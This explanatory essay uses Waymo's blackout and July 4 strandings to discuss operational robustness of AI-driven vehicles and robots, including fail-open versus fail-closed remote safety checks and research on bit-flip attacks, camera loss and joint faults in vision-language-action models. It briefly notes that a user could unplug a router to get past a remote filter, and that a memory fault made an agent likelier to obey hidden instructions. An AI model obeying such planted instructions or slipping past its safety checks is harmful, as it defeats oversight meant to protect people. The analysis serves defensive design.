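Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. With 829 cars in the area, that is an average of nearly two such stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED reported 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

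The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). There was fewer than one long stop for every four of these crossings, even counting the stops that Waymo says happened elsewhere. But one stopped car can hold up everything behind it, so a high success rate per crossing is a poor measure of the effect on the city.

That effect is hard to measure. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. SFMTA says its records probably miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work. It also says it can't always separate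 the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

### Why the requests piled up

Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors in March that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he blamed the later trouble on the blackout's scale combined with the system's caution at completely dark junctions.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the remote staff can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, most cars wait only seconds. If demand rises by a third, to 80 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach the front. Stopped cars can lengthen the queue further by creating confusing traffic, which may lead other cars to ask for help.

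KQED reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or roughly one for every 43. That ratio works when cars need help at different times, but a power cut causes hundreds of them to request it at once.

The order in which staff answer requests also affects delays. Smith noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. If staff answer the oldest request first, they may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff would by itself.

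Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo has also added a triage system and more training for hotline staff, according to SFCTA's account of the March hearing. It would not tell the supervisors how many extra people it had hired for surges, or commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

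Marking a region only helps cars that receive the message, so it could fail in a power cut that also takes down the mobile network. A car could partly make up for this by treating several dark traffic signals in a row as evidence of a blackout.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its rules needed to address. The city wants each company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, and to rehearse it with public agencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman also call for extra permit requirements for large fleets, and that Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo's changes deal mainly with dark traffic lights, while the city's proposal would also cover surges of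 requests with other causes, such as earthquakes.

### Lost signal, busy staff or an unfamiliar road

A driver stuck behind a stopped driverless car can't tell whether it has lost its signal or is waiting for a busy remote assistant, but the company could tell from its logs.

| Problem | What the logs would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communication | The car sent a request that never arrived, or the answer never reached the car | A second network, and a rule on board for what to do without an answer |
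| Overloaded staff | The request arrived quickly but waited a long time for an answer | More staff, fewer requests, a better way of ordering them |
| Unfamiliar road conditions | The car was unsure or made a mistake even though help was available | More training data, better maps and information about current conditions |

Several experts suspected that the cars in San Francisco had lost communication, because mobile networks failed during the power cut. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this two days later, attributing some delays to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" in an email quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo's blog post the next day and its answers to the regulator mention only the volume of requests. The backlog was probably the main cause, since Waymo saw the requests arriving, but a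 weak signal may have added to some delays. Smith raises another possibility, that the cars received advice but their software rejected it.

In the clearest case of lost communication, nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes in June 2022 after they lost contact with a company server, Wired reported at the time. More remote staff could not have moved the cars without that connection.

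Unfamiliar roads can cause trouble even when the network and staff are working normally. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### The strandings of 4 July 2026

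Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, this time because of traffic, which the bridge's closure made worse. More than 30 cars jammed the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that many people nearby lost phone service. In the same report, Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Both problems may have contributed, but Waymo blamed only "extreme traffic congestion".

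Some cars then idled until their batteries were empty and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A stationary driverless car still has to run its computers and sensors. If it used 2 kilowatts and had 10 kilowatt-hours left, it could wait for five hours. In December, nearly all the cars drove away once they got an answer or the road cleared, but a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck. A waiting car should therefore head for a parking place while it still has enough charge to reach one.

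Later that month, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle.

### Failing open and failing closed

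Waymo's confirmation requests are an example of a remote safety check. A phone assistant might send its answers through a filter on a server, and a manufacturer might monitor a robot's plans or keep the ability to send it a stop command. If the link fails, the device can continue without the check or stop until the check is available.

Continuing the service without the check is called failing open, and stopping the service when the check is unavailable is called failing closed. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open so that people can escape, while the lock on a medicine cupboard should usually fail closed. Waymo's cars failed closed in December, because cars that had asked for confirmation waited for an answer before crossing. Judging whether that was worth the gridlock would require knowing how often the assistants told a car not to cross, and Waymo's accounts don't include that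 figure.

The case for failing open is that most requests a filter checks are harmless. Suppose an assistant can't reach its filter 1% of the time, and one request in 10,000 would lead to a harmful answer. Out of a million requests, 10,000 arrive during an outage. Failing closed would refuse 9,999 harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer. Some of those requests may be urgent, since people in a blackout may be asking how to keep medicine cold or where to find shelter.

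The case for failing closed is strongest when a single mistake can cause serious injury or when someone wants to get past the check. The calculation above assumes that outages and harmful requests are unrelated, but a person who wants a forbidden answer can unplug the router first, so that all their requests arrive during an outage. However, failing closed also lets anyone with a radio jammer stop the robot.

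Security researchers tend to favour strict checking. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend that systems of several language models validate every data request, tool use and message between models before it takes effect. If the validator is on a remote server, a device that follows this rule must fail closed during an outage, blocking all of these actions. The researchers also recommend giving each model only the access its current task requires (least privilege). That principle suggests letting the device keep working during an outage, but with fewer permissions.

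For the household robot, the middle course might look like this:

| Action | With the remote check | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Put down whatever it is holding | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drive slowly to its dock | Allowed | Allowed if the path is clear |
| Fold laundry | Allowed | Allowed with low force and nobody within reach |
| Carry a glass or a knife | Allowed after a check | Not allowed to start |
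| Unlock the front door | Allowed after a check | Not allowed |

A small program on the robot can enforce limits on speed and force without interpreting the request. It should run on a separate controller, so that a fault in the main computer doesn't disable both the model and this program. Recognising a knife is harder and may need a model, which can make mistakes.

A robot that has lost its link can't receive a stop command, so the designer can instead make its permission to operate expire. Suppose a server renews the permission every second and each renewal lasts for five seconds. A one-second gap in the Wi-Fi then has no effect, but if the outage continues, the permission runs out and the robot begins its safe stop within five seconds of losing the link. A taxi at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 150 metres in that time. A longer permission lets the robot keep working through longer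 outages but also extends the time when nobody can stop it remotely, so the right length depends on how much harm the robot could do in that time.

No published test of foundation models appears to compare a remote filter with a smaller local one during a real outage, or to measure how many useful requests a reduced list of actions would block. A manufacturer could collect some of the missing evidence by running both filters while the link works and recording every case where their results differ.

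### What else a disconnected device misses

An offline device keeps acting on the last permissions it received. If a household removes a former lodger's access while the robot is disconnected, the robot may still obey the lodger's voice. Sen and Dasgupta list authentication among the problems that unstable links cause. Permissions that expire limit this problem, but they lock out legitimate users if the outage lasts long enough. It would help to vary the lifetime by permission, with perhaps an hour for opening the door and a month for playing music.

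The device also misses urgent fixes and instructions. Sen and Dasgupta warn that the basic software on edge devices can go without security updates for long periods, and a signed update on a storage card helps only once somebody delivers it. Some instructions are out of date within minutes. During the December power cut, San Francisco messaged driverless-car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire in Chinatown. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew heading there, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with the company. Even a company that acts on such a message at once can't pass it to a car without a signal.

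Central logging also stops, often during the period that investigators most want to examine. The device can store its own records and send them later, but video takes a lot of space. At 12 megabits a second, one of the compressed rates that Pohland and colleagues tested for a robot's three cameras, an hour of video needs 5.4 GB and an eight-hour outage about 43 GB. A device with less free storage could keep every command, the link's state and the result of each local safety check, but save video only from the seconds around a stop or a refused action.

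## Is operational robustness a separate axis?

A household robot might drop a glass because of an adversarial sticker, an unfamiliar kitchen or a lost connection. Four premises support treating the lost connection as a different kind of problem:

- Different things vary. Adversarial and distributional tests mostly change the input, while operational tests change the hardware or the link.
- Random faults don't search for weak points, as an opponent does.
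- An improvement in one kind of robustness doesn't reliably carry over to the others.
- The remedies differ.

These premises could support the weaker conclusion that operational robustness is a separate category, or the stronger one that it is an independent axis. It is a separate category if a system can fail operationally while passing every adversarial and distributional test. It is an independent axis only if a system's operational score also doesn't help predict its other scores, and raising one score doesn't change the others. Height and weight, for example, are separate measurements but not independent ones, because tall people tend to be heavier.

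### Different things vary: a worn joint

One objection to the first premise is that a broken part, such as a worn robot joint, often gives the model unusual inputs. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a seven-jointed arm, impairing one joint at a time by locking it, limiting its range or making it stiffer. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks.

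Locking one joint cut π0.5's success rate from 96.6% to 48.4% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 95.8% to 42.3%, averaged over the seven joints. π0.5 never succeeded with the second joint locked, but it completed 86.9% of tasks with the sixth locked. A locked joint makes some tasks physically impossible. High friction doesn't limit the arm's reach, but π0.5 still averaged only 55.1% when one joint had 300 times its normal friction.

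In another test, the researchers ran the arm with a locked joint for varying lengths of time, then unlocked it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model completed the task, even though the arm was working normally again. The fault had moved the arm into positions unlike those in the training data, so an operational fault had caused a distribution shift that remained after the fault was gone.

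The source of a problem still matters. *RobustVLA* (2025) presents a method for training a VLA to withstand disturbed inputs and noisy actions. When Jo and colleagues applied this method to π0.5, success with a locked joint was 47.5%, slightly lower than without the method. They also tried a standard geometric correction that accounts for the locked joint, but success was only 46.8%, even though they specified which joint had locked.

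Their own correction, J-PARC, did better. It is a small add-on network that infers which joint is faulty from the last few movements, then adjusts the VLA's commands for moving the gripper through space, without changing the VLA itself. To train it, the researchers ran each task from the same starting point with a healthy arm and with a locked joint, and taught it to steer the gripper back towards the path the healthy arm took.

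With a locked joint, J-PARC raised the average from 48.4% to 55.2% for π0.5 and from 42.3% to 46.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. With the stiffest joints, it raised π0.5's average from 55.1% to 59.2%, although its training included no stiff joints. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, π0.5 failed every attempt without J-PARC and succeeded in most with it.

J-PARC recovered only about 14% of the success that π0.5 had lost to locked joints, and it needs recordings of a fully working arm doing the task. But it helped where general hardening didn't, probably because it responds to the change in how the arm carried out its commands.

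### A failing camera and the claim about missing sensors

A failing camera is harder to classify. The scene in front of the robot is ordinary and the hardware is broken, so the failure is operational. But to the model's developer, a black or frozen picture is another unusual image, and retraining might help.

Chen, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Foundation Models in Harsh Wireless Environments*, expect foundation models to work well when sensors are missing. They write that such a model can "seamlessly operate with partial observations" because it has a separate encoder for each type of data and can use whichever types are available. They offer no measurements, and a model that can run without a sensor may still perform poorly.

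Robot models often fail when a camera view is missing or out of date. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covers three vision-language-action models and three world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The six models completed 92% to 99% of simulated tasks with both cameras working, 10% to 29% with one view missing, and 17% to 35% with one view out of date. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but in none when the fixed camera showed only black. Delaying that camera's images by one planning cycle cut success to 20% on this task but had no effect on a simpler one.

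The same six models still completed 81% to 93% of tasks when the researchers hid only the target object. Much of this tolerance seems to come from moving to where the target usually is. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 22% when another object stood in that position.

In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched cameras off partway through kitchen tasks that each model could complete with all cameras on. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 kept about 16% of its successes when it lost the wrist camera 30% of the way through a task. The researchers then retrained it on examples with missing cameras and gave it predicted images for as long as these seemed reliable, which raised the figure to 46%. A version given the same amount of extra training, but with no cameras missing, kept 29%.

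The remedy worked less evenly on π0.5. After losing the fixed cameras at the same point, π0.5 kept about half of its successes, up from a third, but it showed no gain after losing the wrist camera. With every camera off, even the improved GR00T kept only 15% of its successes.

Some designs cope much better with a missing sensor. *See What Matters* (2026) describes a VLA that was trained with two cameras and kept a high success rate with only its wrist camera. This tolerance therefore seems to depend on a model's design and training, and we can't safely assume that foundation models in general have it.

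### Random faults do not search for weak points

The best evidence for the second premise comes from a study of robot models with 8-bit weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) compares bit flips chosen to do damage with random ones. The simulated results below come from one set of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
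|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 88% | 0% with 3 flips | 80% with 300 flips |
| π0, simulated | 70% | 0% with about 100 | About the same as with no flips, with 300 |
| π0.5, simulated | 93% | 0% with 300 | 97% with 300 |
| π0.5, real arm | 14 of 20 attempts | 0 of 20 with 100 | 16 of 20 with 100 |

When the researchers repeated the random test on OpenVLA with five different sets of flips, its success rate averaged 90%, so the drop from 88% to 80% was probably chance. On three other sets of tasks, one to five chosen flips reduced its success rate to zero.

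OpenVLA picks each action from a list of tokens, while OpenVLA-OFT calculates it directly. A single deliberately chosen bit flip made OpenVLA-OFT fail. π0 and π0.5, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps, withstood far more flips. The researchers don't know whether the refinement protects them.

When the real arm was tested on putting a block in a bowl, the team altered the weights in software instead of causing physical faults in memory. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and that the device has no error-correcting memory.

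Random faults can do damage, depending on the number format and the error rate. In bfloat16, ten or more random bit flips made OpenVLA-OFT produce invalid numbers. In an 8-bit model the size of OpenVLA, 300 flips correspond to a bit error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the range that Wen and colleagues list for on-chip memory at normal voltage. Their range for systems exposed to radiation would mean 56,000 flips or more, far more than Gao and colleagues tested.

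A stronger objection is that accidents can cluster at bad places and moments without anyone intending it. Wear affects the busiest circuits most, and the San Francisco power cut caused hundreds of taxis to send requests for help just as traffic became hardest to handle. Averaging over evenly spread faults would miss both effects.

But engineers can learn such patterns from records, and the patterns don't change in response to a repair. An opponent looks for the next weak point. Gao and colleagues tested this by protecting some weights and then choosing new bit flips among the rest. Protecting OpenVLA-OFT's output layers, which hold 2.3% of its weights, didn't help, because three flips elsewhere disrupted its actions just as badly.

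Protecting a different 3.1% of the weights worked much better in OpenVLA. Its success rate was 90% without bit flips, 80% after three, 83% after ten and 60% after 100. With a random 3% protected instead, three flips reduced it to 10%. Selective protection didn't work for π0, even when it covered 14% of the part that generates actions.

### Whether gains carry over

The third premise has the most mixed evidence. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) tested the same image classifiers against random and adversarially chosen bit errors, and found that protection against one kind helped with the other. The table gives the share of images that an 8-bit network with 5.5 million weights misclassified. With ten classes, guessing would get 90% wrong.

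| Training | No bit errors | 160 chosen errors | 320 chosen errors | 640 chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with careful rounding | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| With a limit on the size of weights | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| With the limit and random bit errors | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| With the limit and chosen bit errors | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

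Training with random errors did about as well as training with chosen ones against 160 well-placed bit flips, though not against 320. One likely reason is that the random training flipped about 880,000 bits at a time, so the network had learned to tolerate far more damage than 160 well-placed flips cause.

Training with random bit errors in the weights did little to protect the network against bit errors in its inputs. When 0.5% of the bits in the input images had random errors, the network's error rate was 22.8% without this training and 22.4% with it. Adding input errors to the training reduced the rate to 9.1%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 4.6% to 5.5%.

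Making a network robust to doctored inputs may make it less tolerant of hardware faults. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu and Pillai, 2019) found that adversarial robustness lowered fault tolerance, and attributed this to overfitting. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) tested a small network that reads handwritten digits. As more of its weights were set to zero, the adversarially trained version lost accuracy sooner than the ordinary one. With 40% of the weights at zero, its accuracy averaged 70%, but the standard deviation was 31 points over only five runs. These results may not apply to a robot's VLA with a few flipped bits, which is a much larger network with a much lower fault rate.

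Other work suggests that operational and adversarial robustness share causes. *SAMSON* (2022) trains networks to tolerate noisy hardware by making their error less sensitive to small changes in their weights, and it cites earlier research linking this property to adversarial robustness. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) reports that random noise in a chip's analogue circuits, though a hardware flaw, made the chip more resistant to adversarial inputs than digital hardware was.

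The third premise also risks proving too much. If two kinds of robustness counted as separate axes whenever one did not carry over to the other, distributional robustness would itself split into many axes. *RobustVLA* reports that VLAs built to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to disturbed actions, instructions or surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) shows that the robustness of VLAs varies widely with the kind of change, and that they are especially weak when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position changes.

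Whether robustness to one problem carries over to another doesn't determine where the categories divide, but it can help a developer decide which tests can stand in for others. The results for the six models in *LIBERO-VPro* suggest that testing with changed object shapes is no substitute for testing with a missing camera view. FastWAM scored highest with changed shapes (88%) and lowest with a missing view (10%). Apart from one swapped pair, the ranking of all six models on one test is the reverse of their ranking on the other. The three world-action models did better than the three VLAs with changed shapes but worse with missing views, so the reversal may come from that difference in design.

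### Whether the remedies differ

The fourth premise is too strong if it means that each remedy works for only one kind of failure. Retraining helps with a failed camera, checks on stored weights can detect changes caused by either particle strikes or attackers, and a safe stop is useful in nearly every case.

Even a shared remedy often needs a different design for each cause. Ordinary error-correcting memory suits single random flips, but Stutz and colleagues point out that an attacker may aim several flips at the same word. Gao and colleagues estimate that check bytes for a whole 7-billion-weight model would take about 0.9 GB. At the same rate, covering only the vulnerable 3.1% of weights would take about 27 MB. This would be an efficient defense against an attacker, but it would catch only about 3% of particle strikes.

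The person who can apply the remedy may also be different. A developer can train a network with simulated faults, but according to *ESupNNet* (2026), this requires training the whole network, which takes energy and can reduce accuracy when there are no faults. The method also can't use a model that has already been trained and validated. A robot maker can add a checksum instead. Training can't fix some operational failures, such as a flat battery.

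### Radio jamming and deliberate memory faults

Jamming is an adversarial cause of an operational failure. The robot may be unable to distinguish a jammed link from a broken router, and the same onboard fallback helps with both, but the risk estimates differ. Suppose the Wi-Fi drops once a day at a random moment, and the robot spends five minutes a day carrying glasses. On average, a random drop will begin while it is carrying one about once every 288 days. A jammer who can see into the kitchen could cause this every day.

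Designers therefore can't use past outages to predict how often a jammer will strike, and a second radio link may not help if the jammer can block both. They should assume the link will fail at the worst moment and check that the robot can still put the glass down.

Memory faults caused on purpose are also adversarial, even though the damage is in the hardware. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that caused eight bit flips in a GPU's memory, more than the one to five needed to attack OpenVLA. But the bits an attacker can reach depend on the device and on where the model is stored in memory, so their figures measure how vulnerable the weights are, not how easy the attack would be to carry out.

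The positions of flipped bits can help indicate whether an accident or an attack caused them. If accidental flips were spread evenly, three flips would all land in OpenVLA's vulnerable 3.1% only about once in 34,000 cases. But a worn memory chip could also produce a cluster, so an investigator would need to test the chip before blaming an attacker.

### The case for a single framework

Some researchers prefer to treat these problems together. The taxonomy of faults, errors and failures includes malicious faults, and Das and colleagues review both accidental and deliberate bit flips. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) goes further and treats a doctored image as a fault in the input. It proposes measuring many kinds of fault in the same way, by how much information still gets through the model at a given strength of attack.

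There is a good argument for studying operational robustness together with adversarial and distributional robustness. Operators rarely know the cause when a robot first misbehaves, and separate teams can miss how problems interact. For example, a memory fault made Rubey and colleagues' agent more likely to obey hidden instructions. A security team testing fault-free hardware would not have found this, nor would a reliability team testing ordinary tasks.

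A single score is harder to defend, because the tester still has to choose between averaging over disturbances and looking for the worst one. OpenVLA's success rate is 80% under the first approach and zero under the second. It makes more sense to use one framework for recording incidents and planning responses, with separate measurements for random faults, changed conditions and deliberate attacks.

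### Sorting cases by cause and place

Such a framework could sort each case by what caused it and where it first takes effect.

| Where it takes effect | Accident | Changed conditions | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A camera stops working | An unfamiliar, dimly lit kitchen | An adversarial sticker |
| Weights | A particle flips a stored bit | Heat makes bits flip more often | Someone flips chosen bits |
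| Computation | A defective circuit adds wrongly | A hot processor slows down | Someone lowers the chip's voltage |
| Link | The router breaks | The taxi enters a tunnel | Someone jams the radio |
| Body | A motor burns out | A joint grows stiff with wear | Someone holds the arm |

The table settles most arguments about where a case belongs. A jammed radio and a broken router can use the same fallback because they are in the same row, but they need different risk estimates because their columns differ. A worn joint is operational whether it counts as an accident or a changed condition, so there is no need to choose between the two.

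Adversarial robustness covers the whole right-hand column of the table. Distributional robustness, in the sense used here, covers only the cell for changed inputs. Operational robustness covers the other nine cells, which range from a flipped bit to a burnt-out motor. Even a single score for operational robustness would hide a lot, because a robot may handle a dropped link well and a stiff joint badly.

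The rows also suggest that protection tends to carry over only between errors in the same part of the system. Training with random errors in the weights helped against chosen errors in those weights but not against errors in the inputs, and hardening against disturbed inputs and actions didn't help with a faulty joint. The noisy analogue chip is an exception, because noise in its computation protected against doctored inputs.

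Operational robustness therefore qualifies as a separate category. OpenVLA kept working through 300 random bit flips but failed after three chosen ones, and π0.5 handled ordinary scenes well until a camera or a joint failed. The evidence that it is an independent axis, unrelated to the other kinds of robustness, is much weaker. Stutz and colleagues found that protection against random errors also helped with chosen ones, while Duddu and Pillai found that adversarial robustness made networks less tolerant of faults.

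Those relationships come from small networks, and none of the studies above measures all three kinds of robustness on the same foundation model. To test independence, researchers could score a few dozen VLAs on unfamiliar scenes, adversarial images, random bit flips and dropped links, and see how well each score predicts the others. They would also need to improve one kind of robustness at a time and measure the rest again, since two scores can rise together just because newer models are better overall.
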